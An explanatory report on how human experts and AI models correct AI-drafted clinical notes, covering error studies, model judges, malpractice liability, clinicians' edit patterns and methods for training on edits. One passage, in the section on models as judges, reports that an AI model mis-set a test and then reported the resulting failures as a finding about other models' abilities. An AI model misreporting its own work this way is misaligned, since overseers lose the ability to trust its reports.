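Hospitals once routinely paid medical transcriptionists to correct the text that speech recognition software produced from physicians' dictation. The transcriptionist edited the text while listening to the recording, and the physician then reviewed and signed the note. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) compared the software's text, the transcriptionist's edited version and the signed note with a careful transcript of the recording, for 217 notes by 144 physicians at two US health systems.

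Errors affected 7.4% of words after the software, 0.4% after the transcriptionist and 0.3% after the physician. The counts behind those rates show what each person removed:

| Kind of error | After the software | After the transcriptionist | After the physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words left out | 2,829 | 174 | 133 |
| Words added | 2,200 | 99 | 81 |
| Wrong words | 2,482 | 171 | 99 |
| Numbers and punctuation | 650 | 17 | 15 |
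| All errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |

Transcriptionists removed 94% of the errors and physicians removed 29% of the rest, net of any errors they added. The share of notes with at least one clinically significant error (one that could plausibly change how a reader interprets the note) fell from 63.6% to 14.7% after the transcriptionist's review and to 7.8% after the physician's. So most of the improvement that literature reviews on dictation attribute to human review happened before the physician saw the note.

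Transcriptionists went first and took the easy errors, leaving physicians with rarer and harder ones, so the comparison doesn't show that transcriptionists were three times as good at finding errors. The researchers also consulted the transcriptionist's version while preparing the reference transcript, so they may have overlooked some of the transcriptionists' mistakes. Physicians did better on clinically significant errors, removing 20 of the 41.

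Transcriptionists removed more than 90% each of the missing, added and wrong words, presumably because they could hear what the physician had said. Of the errors that remained, physicians removed 42% of the wrong words but only 24% of the missing words and 18% of the added ones. They did best with nonsensical substitutions, which fell from 31 to 12, and medication errors, which fell from 15 to 6. Errors in diagnoses fell only from 21 to 18, and all 15 errors about the physical examination remained. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with physicians noticing what looks wrong without comparing the text with anything.

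Some physicians probably didn't read the notes at all. Where a recording was unintelligible, the transcriptionist left a row of question marks for the physician to fill in, and 16 of the signed notes still contained one. In three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Physicians signed half the notes more than 23 hours after the transcriptionist returned them, when their memory of the patient was no longer fresh.

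Still, physicians added information to 59 of the notes and deleted some from 37, which transcriptionists could not do. Zhou and colleagues measured errors against what the physician had dictated, so a wrong dose typed as dictated would not count as an error, and a physician who corrected it would get no credit. The error counts therefore leave out part of the signing expert's contribution.

A transcriptionist would probably not do as well with a model's draft. Dictation software made some errors that any attentive reader can spot, like "cereal high resolution anoscopy" for "serial". Others, such as the wrong drug name, looked normal on the page, but a transcriptionist could settle them within seconds by checking the recording. A language model's draft rarely contains nonsense, and checking the recording doesn't settle whether an omission was right. According to O'Kane and colleagues, ambient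 software invented content in 1.47% of note sentences and lost relevant content from 3.45% of transcript sentences. About 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

Scribes can catch inventions more easily than omissions, because they can search the recording for a source and mark the sentence if there isn't one. To catch an omission, a scribe has to know which of a patient's remarks matter. Physicians should do better at this because they have the medical knowledge, but they mostly left omissions and additions alone in the dictated notes. The errors they caught most often were nonsense words, which a fluent draft doesn't contain.

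Some health systems have scribes check ambient drafts anyway. In one such service that O'Kane and colleagues describe, physicians' billed work rose by 12.1%, and their documentation outside working hours rose at first but fell by the end of the study. The software and the scribes were introduced together, so we can't tell from these figures what the scribes contributed. The transcriptionist's original job is disappearing. In a test on narrated orthodontic records, an experimental system that combined speech recognition with a language model got 3.7% of words wrong, compared with a usual benchmark of about 6% for professional transcribers.

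### Models that correct other models

In translation, having one model correct another's output is called automatic post-editing. The correcting model receives the source sentence and a machine translation, and writes a revised translation. Developers usually train it on triples of the source, the draft and a professional's corrected version, like those in the discharge example.

Such models have a record of making good drafts worse. At WMT 2023, a machine translation competition, none of the systems that tried to correct English–Marathi translations improved them. To find out why, Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Confident but Wrong*, trained three fairly small models on translators' corrections of machine translations from English into Sinhala. In literary texts, the drafts needed 24.98 edits per 100 words to match the translators' versions, and 25.85 after one of the models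 had corrected them. In a sample of 200 sentences that all needed a change, that model copied 71.5% word for word, and 4% of its outputs matched the translator's version.

They then tested whether the model could distinguish its good edits from its bad ones by gradually raising a penalty for departing from the draft. If some edits were useful, a moderate penalty should have removed more bad edits than good ones, and the result should have beaten the draft. No penalty achieved this, so the best the model could do on these texts was to copy the draft. Relaxing the penalty wherever the model was confident brought the figure back up to 25.72, so its confidence didn't separate useful edits from needless ones. A hospital should therefore be sceptical of a rule that accepts a model's correction whenever the model's confidence is high.

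Wijesiri and colleagues suspect that the training data caused the problem. The translators could improve style as well as fix errors, and 49.5% of a sample of their literary corrections were purely stylistic. The training data therefore included correct sentences changed for no reason the model could learn. The model's edits did improve news texts, where most corrections were mechanical, even though those drafts were much better to begin with. Physicians' edits also mix repairs with stylistic preferences, which is a reason to expect the same problem from a model trained on them.

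The result has limits. Current commercial models are hundreds of times larger than these and make far fewer clumsy edits. The scoring is also harsh because it compares the model's edit with one translator's edit of the same draft, so a different but equally good correction counts as an error.

Even a much better corrector can do harm when the draft is already good. The spoil rate is the share of correct statements that a corrector makes wrong. If 50 of a draft's 1,000 statements are wrong, a model with a catch rate of 80% repairs 40 of them. If it also spoils 10% of the 950 correct statements, it adds 95 errors, and the total rises from 50 to 105. The model reduces the total only if its spoil rate is below about 4.2%, or below about 0.8% if only ten of the 1,000 statements are wrong.

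One remedy is to keep an edit only when a separate scorer prefers it to the draft. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Cohere did this to prepare training data for a translation model. One model wrote a draft and a stronger one edited it. A language model then scored both against the source text, and the researchers kept the pair only if the edit was a clear improvement. In a related procedure, one model marked errors and another repaired them, for up to ten rounds, and the researchers discarded drafts in which the first model found none.

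In the example of 1,000 statements, suppose the scorer accepts 90% of the model's repairs and 20% of its harmful changes. Then 36 errors are repaired and 19 new ones are added, so the total number of errors falls from 50 to 33. If the scorer shares the editor's preferences and accepts 60% of the harmful changes, with the same 90% of repairs, the total rises to 71, which is worse than leaving the drafts alone. The benefit depends almost entirely on the scorer. When Cohere used a language model as the judge in a later stage of training, quality dropped in a few languages that the judge handled poorly.

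No scorer can make up for missing information either. One that has only the patient's chart would reject the physician's correct furosemide dose.

### Models as judges of expert work

A scorer that favours text like its own will accept too many of a model's edits and too few of a person's. There is a fair amount of evidence that language models have this bias. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) cites an experiment in which models screened job applicants' résumés. The models consistently preferred résumés they had written to ones written by people, with a measured bias of 68% to 88%, even when the researchers controlled for content quality.

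If the model that drafted a summary also checked the physician's edits, this bias could lead it to recommend going back to the draft. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier studies found models favouring their own judgements, and those of other models in the same family, even after allowing for real differences in quality. A model may simply favour a certain style, both writing in it and rating it highly. An experiment in Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* fits this explanation. The researchers had two coding agents grade 25 pieces of code with randomly assigned author labels. Neither agent gave meaningfully higher grades to code labelled as its own company's, and both slightly preferred code labelled as human. If the preference is for a style and not a name, hiding who wrote each version won't remove it. Using a checker from another developer should help more,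 though models trained on similar text may share some preferences.

Models can also fail to recognise a fault they have caused. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own staff's jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was good enough at a simple chart-making task for Epoch to automate part of the work.

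In Epoch's tests, models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that called for judgement. Checking whether one text contains a point from another is clearly defined, and the model judge in Seegmiller and colleagues' study agreed with experts on it 96% of the time. This suggests using a model to look for specific faults, such as a statement the chart doesn't support or a test result the summary leaves out. The model's own preferences would have more influence if it were asked which of two versions is better.

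### Who gets the blame

A scribe or a model can find an error, but the signing expert is responsible for the document, and that affects which of their corrections she will accept.

The best evidence comes from a mock-jury experiment about a brain scan. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein and colleagues had 282 people read about a patient with signs of a stroke. An AI system correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a drug that dissolves clots, bled further and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version of the story, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the same radiologist read it before seeing the flag and again afterwards. (This is not the double reading used in breast screening, where, as *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched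 double-reading breast screening cohort* explains, two radiologists read each case and a further step settles their disagreements.)

With one reading, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) with two readings. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11. The radiologist's mistake and the harm to the patient were the same in both versions, so participants were reacting to how the radiologist had worked.

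AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that the result with two readings was about the same as in scenarios without any AI. So the extra reading may have only removed the penalty for contradicting an AI that turned out to be right. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see a single reading as passive deference to the AI, which is odd because this radiologist had overruled it. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein guesses that people overestimate AI's accuracy. In the team's other experiments, participants who knew the AI's error rate were more sympathetic to a radiologist who wrongly disagreed with it.

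Suppose a hospital adds a model that checks discharge summaries and raises flags. If a physician dismisses a flag that was right, she leaves a record that a lawyer can use, so it is safest for her to accept every flag, including the false ones. Study co-author Grayson Baird makes this point about radiologists in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, adding that patients then face unnecessary tests and worry. In discharge summaries, accepting false flags would add extra caveats and follow-up appointments. A developer who collected the physician's edits would take her acceptance as evidence that the flags were correct.

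The team's earlier work found that participants were also more lenient when the radiologist and the AI had made the same mistake. If that carries over to documents, a physician who omits a nodule that the draft also omitted faces less legal risk than one who deletes a correct warning. Legal pressure would then push her towards the draft in the cases where an independent check would be most useful.

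All this extrapolates from one written scenario that participants read online. Most real malpractice cases settle out of court, and the experiment didn't test whether a second reading protects a radiologist when the AI misses the problem too. But a hospital can act on it with little effort by measuring how often its checker's flags are wrong and keeping that figure on file. It can also let a physician dismiss a flag with a short reason, such as "dose changed at bedside", which protects her and gives the developer the explanation that edits usually lack.

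### Dividing the work

For most everyday documents, the signing expert should probably stay the main corrector, with a model checking the draft against the record for faults. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes a similar proposal for radiology, in which AI first gathers the clinical context from the health record and the radiologist then applies expert judgement. For a discharge summary, the model would list unsupported statements and test results missing from the draft. The physician would make every change herself, so the model could not directly spoil correct passages.

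A model checker works only if the signing expert reads its flags, so it can't raise many false ones. If it raises five flags per summary, each takes her 30 seconds and one in five is right, she spends two and a half minutes for each real fault. That is worth her time for a missed nodule but not for a missing comma, so the hospital should restrict the checker to faults that could affect treatment. The checker and the drafting model should also come from different model families.

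When there is a recording and the documents are long, a scribe can check the draft before the physician sees it, removing statements that have no source and leaving a question wherever the recording doesn't settle the matter. The dictation study suggests that the software should block signing while a question remains open, since physicians signed 16 notes with blanks in them. It also suggests that the physician should see the note the same day, while she still remembers what the patient said. The hospital has to keep the recording long enough for the scribe to use it. A model seems likely to become as good as the scribe at tracing statements to the recording before long. If it does, the scribe would be worth paying only if she finds omissions better than the model does, which a hospital could test by deliberately leaving facts out of drafts.

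A developer who wants corrections for monitoring or training needs a different arrangement, because the physician's edits aren't meant to be complete. An independent specialist and a model can mark the faults in a random sample of original drafts without seeing each other's marks, and another specialist can settle the disagreements. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* tested a version of this on photographs of the retina. This required substantially less human reading than using two human readers, and accuracy was comparable in selected settings. If the specialist and the model disagree on 30 of 100 drafts, people do 130 readings in total, compared with 230 if two specialists disagree equally often.

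The person who settles disagreements never sees faults that both the specialist and the model miss, so some drafts in the sample should contain planted omissions. The signing expert is still needed when a mark concerns something only she could know, such as a dose that differs from the chart. Someone has to ask her before the developer records it as an error, and within a day or two, or her answer won't be worth much.

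## What clinicians change in real drafts

Independent specialists are expensive, so most developers will start with the edits that signing experts make anyway. A sample of these edits is worth reading before training on any, but few are public because notes contain patients' private details. Most of the published evidence comes from one health system, at the University of California, Irvine, whose researchers released several studies of visit notes in 2026. The studies use overlapping sets of notes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

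### Pairing drafts with signed notes

Irvine's clinicians used ambient software from two companies. It drafts up to four sections of a note: the history of the present illness, the physical exam, the test results, and the assessment and plan, which gives the diagnosis and what to do about it. The researchers paired each drafted section with the clinician's final version and compared the two using a diff, a program that finds a short list of changes to turn one text into the other.

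Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, started with 98,331 pairs of drafts and final texts and excluded 32,034, about a third, because the final text was empty. The clinicians may have rejected those drafts, or the text may have gone missing when the hospital exported it. If the clinicians rejected them, the analysis omits their most negative judgments of the model's work.

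A diff shows which words changed, but someone has to read them to know what the change was about. For *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, the Irvine team ran a diff on 200 notes edited by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties and found 1,804 changes, nearly half of them replacements. The team grouped these into 713 edit units, each the smallest run of whole sentences containing a change, and eight people labelled the units by subject. Their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

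The first two readers stopped finding new kinds of edit after about 70 notes, so a developer could get a fair picture of the edits from a sample of similar size. That sample would still miss some rare kinds, because an edit that occurs in one note in 100 has about an even chance of being absent from 70.

### What edit distance hides

Edit distance gives every word the same weight. Changing furosemide from 40 mg to 80 mg doubles the dose but changes only one character. Moving an accurate 50-word paragraph to another part of the note counts as 100 word edits, because a simple diff records 50 deletions and 50 insertions. In their tutorial for translation researchers, *Edit Distances and Their Applications to Downstream Tasks* (2024), do Carmo and Kanojia treat moving text as a basic editing action, alongside inserting, deleting and replacing. They warn that edit distances imperfectly record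 both the errors in machine output and the work of fixing them.

The result also depends on what the developer divides by. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot at Davis in which the vendor divided the number of changed words by the length of the finished note. This formula makes cutting look much more drastic than adding. If a physician deletes 100 words from a 200-word draft, 100 words remain and the formula gives 100% changed, even though every word she signed came from the draft. If she instead adds 200 words, the note has 400 words and the formula gives 50%.

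A high editing figure also doesn't mean that the draft was bad. The ear, nose and throat specialists at Davis changed a median of 34% of the words in their notes, about four times the figure for family physicians. Yet they gave all 26 drafts they assessed the top score, meaning no safety concerns. This is weak evidence, because there were only three of these specialists and the editing figure covers just 21 notes, but it suggests that people can rewrite a third of a note without thinking anything was wrong with it.

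Edit distance is a moderately good measure of effort. In *MindCopilot*, Fang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared several measures with the time writers spent revising a model's suggestions in general, non-medical writing. Ordinary edit distance had a correlation of 0.59 with editing time, accounting for about a third of the variation. A version that gives more weight to changes of fact and meaning had a correlation of 0.69, accounting for nearly half. The gap could be wider for clinical notes, since a physician may spend five minutes checking a dose and one second typing it.

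Some vendors nevertheless measure a product's value by the text that experts keep. *KnowBench* (2026), from the documentation company Knowtex, argues that this measure is stronger for clinical notes than for computer code, partly because the clinician legally attests to the note. Having to sign does give physicians more reason to check the text, but they also sign text they haven't read, and the measure counts that text as valuable too.

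### What they add, remove and reword

Most of the edits that the Irvine team labelled by hand concerned clinical facts:

| Subject of the edit | Share of edit units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% | "EEG not done" deleted |
| Symptoms | 30.3% | "Cramping" to "Cramping at night" |
| Medication | 27.3% | "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID" |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% | "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy" |
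| Past medical history | 18.9% | An earlier visit to a kidney specialist added |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% | "lives with spouse" added |
| Everyday or medical wording | 7.2% | "pain" to "myalgia" |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% | "due to" to "likely due to" |

(One unit can have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Keppra is an epilepsy drug, and BID means twice a day.)

The table probably overstates how often clinicians corrected facts. The labels covered facts, wording and tone, but not shortening or rearranging, which the team describes as common. If a clinician deleted a repeated sentence about a blood test, the readers had to file the deletion under tests. The readers also didn't check whether the draft or the edit was right.

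Much of the editing seems to be shortening. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary that matches everyday terms with medical ones, such as "high blood pressure" with "hypertension", to count both kinds in 71,173 drafted sections and their final versions. Everyday terms fell by 28% and medical terms by 29%, whereas medical terms should have become more common if clinicians were mainly translating patients' language. When an everyday term disappeared, its medical equivalent newly appeared in the same section only about one time in a hundred.

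The section clinicians edit most depends on the measure. They deleted about 19 everyday terms from the average history, 13 from the assessment and plan, five from the results and three from the physical exam. As a share of the draft, they cut the most from the results, 73%, compared with 43% from the history. The assessment and plan gained the most medical terms, about nine per section. An earlier Irvine analysis that Guo and colleagues cite also found the most intensive editing there.

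Emergency doctors in Melbourne lengthened the drafts instead. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) compared 248 drafts with the notes that 20 doctors put in the record. The doctors added 18,140 words and deleted 2,274. Their drafts were short, with a median of 168 words for the whole note, whereas those that Zhou and colleagues analysed averaged 205 words for a single section. Whether people add or cut text may therefore depend largely on the draft's length.

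The Melbourne team also used a language model to check whether the additions were in the transcripts. (The software's maker is among the team's affiliations.) Of 872 additions, 722 (83%) were, which means the drafting model had the information and left it out. Developers can learn most from these edits. Additions to the management plan were in the transcript least often, at 77%, perhaps because doctors settle part of the plan after leaving the patient. Notes averaged 3.5 additions, so if the other 17% were spread at random, about half the notes would gain at least one fact the drafting model never had. This is close to Jeong and colleagues' estimate of over 45%.

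### The reasons clinicians give

Some edits described in the interviews by Guo and colleagues simply corrected errors. In one visit, the software had recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own. In another, a nurse came in to discuss a chemotherapy order for somebody else, and the order ended up in the draft.

Clinicians also edit drafts to follow the customs of their specialty, a reason that 25 of the 30 mentioned. Rheumatologists wanted disease activity graded as low, moderate or high. A neurosurgeon adds the number of weeks of physiotherapy a patient has tried, because insurers require it before they approve an operation. A draft without that number is accurate and complete by most doctors' standards, but an insurer could refuse the operation because of the omission.

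Billing can also make a note longer. One clinician who treats cancer described writing out every detail of a consent discussion to "list everything, just to be able to bill". Another pointed out that time spent on options the patient turned down still counts towards the bill. But many colleagues were cutting drafts because they found them wordy, so two clinicians could have good reasons to edit the same draft in opposite directions.

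A small edit can have more than one explanation. A clinician who deletes "EEG not done" may be correcting a serious error, because the patient did have an EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity), or may just prefer to leave out tests that nobody ordered.

Clinicians also adapt what they say during the visit. When a patient points to a rash, one clinician now says aloud that it is on the right arm so that the software can record it. Such habits reduce the number of edits without any change to the model, so developers should not attribute a drop in edits over a clinician's first months entirely to the model.

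### Heavy and light editors

Cho and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group 207 clinicians with similar editing habits, based on each clinician's average change in the number of everyday terms and share of sections left unchanged. The 175 moderate editors removed an average of 16.5 everyday terms, while the 28 heavy editors removed an average of 133. The remaining four clinicians changed almost nothing.

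The researchers told the algorithm to find three groups, so that number is not a finding. The sorting is also based on everyday terms, so someone who corrected only wrong doses, even all of them, could be placed among the four. The heavy group is easier to interpret. These clinicians removed more everyday terms than an average draft contained across all its sections, which was about 108. They must have had unusually long drafts, and some of them probably discarded the text and wrote their own.

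Pooling everyone's edits gives the heavy editors a lot of influence. The 28 heavy editors are 14% of the 207 clinicians, but if every clinician had written the same number of notes, those 28 would account for about 56% of the net reduction in everyday terms. A developer who used the pooled edits to measure how much clinicians shorten drafts would mostly be measuring the habits of 28 people. The four light editors distort the data in another way, because they supply drafts that appear to need no correction.

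Workloads are far from equal. At Davis, one physician produced 809 notes, more than a tenth of the pilot's total, and another produced ten. The average share of words each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. If the busiest physician edits lightly, the pooled figures will make the drafts look better than most of the physicians found them.

Splitting the data by specialty may not help much, because Cho and colleagues found no significant difference in editing between broad specialty groups. It would be better to calculate figures for each clinician first and limit how many edits any one person contributes. That stops a few people from dominating the data, but it doesn't show whose edits are better, since the heavy editors may be fussy or may be the only ones checking properly.

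### Added hedging

A hedge is a word or phrase that signals uncertainty, such as "possibly" or "cannot rule out". In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched 62,811 pairs of sections for 536 such terms. Where clinicians had reworded a sentence, they removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381. The changes shifted 3,440 sections towards doubt and 2,516 towards certainty.

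This is weaker evidence of growing caution than it seems, because the reworded passages also got longer, from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45. Hedges per 100 words barely changed, from 2.9 to 3.0. The list of hedging terms includes "or" and "if", which often express no doubt. The main comparison also leaves out sentences that clinicians deleted or wrote from scratch, which far outnumbered the reworded ones. The study therefore can't show whether signed notes as a whole hedge more than drafts do. The most frequent swap, from "likely" to "possibly", does express more doubt, but it occurred only 71 times.

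Adding a hedge corrects a draft that was more certain than the evidence allowed. One interviewed clinician says "possibly" during the visit, and then "the AI writes it as if it's definitive". A second reviewer can settle that case by playing the recording. In another Irvine note, the draft gave a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, a disease of the muscles and skin. After a blood test for it came back negative, the clinician changed the diagnosis to a suspected drug rash, and the test result in the chart supports that edit.

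The clinician who writes "low suspicion for lupus" to protect herself legally is a harder case, because her hedge can also be accurate. It helps the next doctor only if she uses it selectively. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients with "low suspicion" in their notes turn out to have lupus, compared with one of every 1,000 with "not lupus". The next doctor can then use the wording to decide whom to watch. If she writes "low suspicion" for everybody, every note is defensible, but the next doctor can't tell which patients she was worried about.

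Following patients takes years, so a developer needs a quicker rule. The simplest is to accept an added hedge as a correction when the recording or the chart contains a reason for doubt, and to treat other added hedges as unexplained until the clinician gives a reason. This will misclassify some honest doubts that nobody voiced. Clinicians may also have a legal reason to add a hedge and, because billing rewards a specific diagnosis, a financial reason to remove one.

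### Added stigmatising terms

Some edits can make a note worse for the patient. Zhou and colleagues searched 66,297 pairs of drafted and final sections for 251 stigmatising terms, which can sound judgemental or blaming. At least one term appeared in 21.4% of drafted sections and 24.0% of final ones. Clinicians added a new term in 5,453 sections and removed one in 3,307.

Many of these terms are harmless in context. A third of the 7,253 additions are "states", "control" or "failure", usually in phrases like "patient states", "blood pressure control" and "heart failure". The list even includes "non-alcoholic". Some additions are harder to excuse. Clinicians introduced "refused" 109 times and removed it 12 times. They also introduced "apparently" 853 times, which is also a hedge but usually casts doubt on the patient's account rather than on a diagnosis.

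The researchers had no notes written without a draft, so they can't say whether the software increases or reduces such language overall. Clinicians might use even more of it without a draft. But the result undermines the assumption that the final text is always better than the draft. Patients can now read their notes, and a patient might well prefer the draft.

### What the log leaves open

An edit log is good evidence of where drafts fall short of what clinicians will sign. If most of a hospital's rheumatologists keep adding a grade of disease activity, the drafts should include one when the information is available, even if the developer doesn't know why each doctor adds it. The evidence is strongest when many clinicians independently make the same edit and the recording or chart supports it, and weakest when the edit comes from one person who edits a lot and nothing in the record explains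 it.

None of this shows that the signed note is right. The Irvine studies compared drafts with final notes, not with what happened in the visit, and the log doesn't include errors that nobody edited. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) discusses a question from Coiera and Fraile-Navarro about whether evaluations of this software use measures that affect care. That question applies to edit rates, which can fall without patients being any better off.

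Mistakes in signed notes can also return in later drafts. *KnowBench* acknowledges that clinical notes contain a lot of duplicated text and that Knowtex's own system draws on signed notes. If such a system drafts the next note for the man with heart failure from the discharge summary that left out his lung nodule, the new draft will probably leave it out too. A reviewer who compares the two will find that they agree, and if the patient's next doctor makes no changes, the log will record the draft as perfect.

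## Training a model on corrections

After reading a sample of clinicians' edits, a developer has to decide how a model should learn from the rest. The four main methods all start from the same record of context x, draft y and final text y′. Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model produces text y from context x.

In the invented discharge summary, for example, x is the patient's chart, and y and y′ differ only in the physician's two edits, the furosemide dose and the physiotherapist's visit.

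### Four ways to learn from one edited summary

The simplest method is to imitate the final text. The developer adjusts the model to increase the average, over all edited drafts, of

log π(y′ | x)

Developers call this supervised fine-tuning. After training, the model is more likely to write "once daily" and to leave out the physiotherapist when given a chart like this one. The training objective doesn't include the draft, but the draft shares most of its words with the signed summary, so making the summary more likely tends to make the draft more likely too. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) found this in machine translation, where training on the corrected translations also raised the probability of the faulty ones.

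A developer can instead train the model to prefer the final text to the draft. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to do this, increases

log σ( β log [π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] )

Here π₀ is the model before training, σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the original. Before training, both ratios are 1 and σ gives 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the signed summary and halves that of the draft, then with β = 1 the value rises to σ(log 4), which is 0.8.

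The third option treats edit distance as a cost. The physician's edits came to 10 words. The developer first trains a cost model f(x, y) to predict such numbers, then trains the drafting model to write texts that minimise, on average,

f(x, y) + β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The cost model is given only the total, so it would need many other summaries to determine that the invented physiotherapist visit accounts for nine of the words and the wrong dose for one. Even then, the dose would count a ninth as much as the visit, although it could do the patient more harm.

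Finally, the developer can leave the model as it is, ask a language model to describe what the user seems to want, and add the description to the prompt for similar documents. From these two edits, the model might infer "prefers once-daily diuretics and no mention of physiotherapy", which would be a dangerous instruction for the next patient with heart failure. But a physician can read and delete that sentence, which she can't do with a change to the model's parameters.

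All four methods learn from the dose change as readily as from the deletion, even though the new dose wasn't in the chart.

### SALT and CIPHER

*Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) describes an early attempt to train a model on clinicians' edits. Its method, SALT, aligns the draft with the edited text word by word. Training then raises the probability of words the clinician kept or added and lowers the probability of words the clinician removed. In the paper's example, "patient takes one aspirin daily" becomes "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". SALT raises the probability of "patient", "aspirin" and the new words, and lowers the probability of "takes", "one" and "daily".

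If the model assigns probability p to a word, the loss is −log p when it should write the word and −log(1 − p) when it should avoid it. For example, if the model should avoid "daily", the loss falls from 2.3 to 0.1 as the probability of that word falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

The training data came from 70 notes, ten from each of seven physicians. On other edited summaries, the model scored 57.8 out of 100 for word overlap after imitation and 58.4 after SALT. Both methods made the model worse at its original task, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. With imitation, its score on old data fell from 36.1 to 34.3. Mixing in one old example for every two new ones and applying SALT to both raised the score on old data to 36.3 and the score on edited summaries to 60.4.

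SALT also did slightly better than DPO in a test on GPT-2, a small and now very old model. Yao and colleagues suggest that DPO suits edits badly because it penalises the whole draft, even though clinicians had changed only about 6% of the words. The differences are small, and the scores measure closeness to the edited text, so a model that learned a clinician's mistakes would score well. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether a clinician had fixed an error or followed a personal preference.

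A year later, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, tried written descriptions. They call the general approach PRELUDE and their algorithm CIPHER. For each new document, CIPHER does the following:

1. It finds the most similar earlier documents and the preferences it inferred from their edits.
2. A language model merges these preferences into one description, which goes into the prompt for the draft.
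3. The user edits the draft.
4. If the edits exceed a set size, a language model writes a new description to explain them. Otherwise the algorithm stores the description it has just used.

GPT-4 simulated a user whose hidden preferences depended on the kind of document, such as wanting bullet points for Wikipedia articles. Over 200 documents, CIPHER reduced the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with no learning.

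Two simpler methods inferred a single description for all kinds of document, and they increased the editing of summaries by 20% and 35%. A hospital might have the same problem if it merged the habits of every specialty into one instruction.

Three people also edited a sample of drafts and left 60% of CIPHER's unchanged, compared with 77% of those from a model that knew the true preference. But the researchers told them which preference to apply, so the test covers style and not errors of fact. For style, this is probably the best of the four methods. One clinician's liking for bullet points doesn't have to affect everyone else's notes, and because the model doesn't change, the developer doesn't have to repeat its safety tests.

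### When imitation is enough

Misra and colleagues compared the other three methods mathematically. Their target is the model whose drafts need the least editing, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. That goal is sensible for emails but weaker for discharge summaries, because it doesn't count errors that nobody corrects.

Their main assumption, which they call the balance equation, links the user's edits to this target:

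q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x)

Here q is the probability that the user turns one text into another, and π\* is the target model. If the target model is four times as likely to write text A as text B, the user must be four times as likely to change B into A as to change A into B.

A user can miss many errors and still satisfy the equation, as long as she rarely introduces new ones. However, the theory treats whatever users consistently move towards as right, so if clinicians keep changing "not lupus" to "low suspicion for lupus" for legal protection and never change it back, the hedge becomes part of the target.

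The proofs also assume that the user has a probability of at least γ of producing the best text from any draft. One round of editing then leaves at most 1 − γ of the distance between the drafts and the target. If that distance is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, up to 0.4 can remain after editing when γ is 0.2, and up to 0.05 when γ is 0.9.

This remainder limits imitation. More data brings the model closer to the texts users sign, but those texts still fall short of the target, so the bound on the model's error includes a term that more data can't reduce. The bounds for preference learning and cost learning have no such term, because even a partial improvement shows which of two texts is better.

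Preference learning also needs edited pairs that cover the kinds of text a trained model might write. Cost learning also needs an original model that sometimes writes good drafts, and costs that are simple enough to predict. For all three methods, halving the permitted error takes about four times as much data. The bounds give an amount of data that is sufficient but may not be necessary, so they can guide what to try first but don't prove that one method beats another.

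Misra and colleagues also propose two ways to combine methods. The developer can add the imitation and preference objectives together and train one model on the sum. Or the developer can train several models separately and choose between them during use. For each new document, the system picks the model with the lowest value of

average edit cost − α√(log t / N)

where N is the number of drafts that model has written and t is the total number so far. The subtracted term gives little-used models a chance. Suppose α is 0.5 and t is 100. A model that averages 0.30 over 80 drafts scores 0.18, and one that averages 0.35 over 20 drafts scores 0.11, so the less-tested model writes the next draft.

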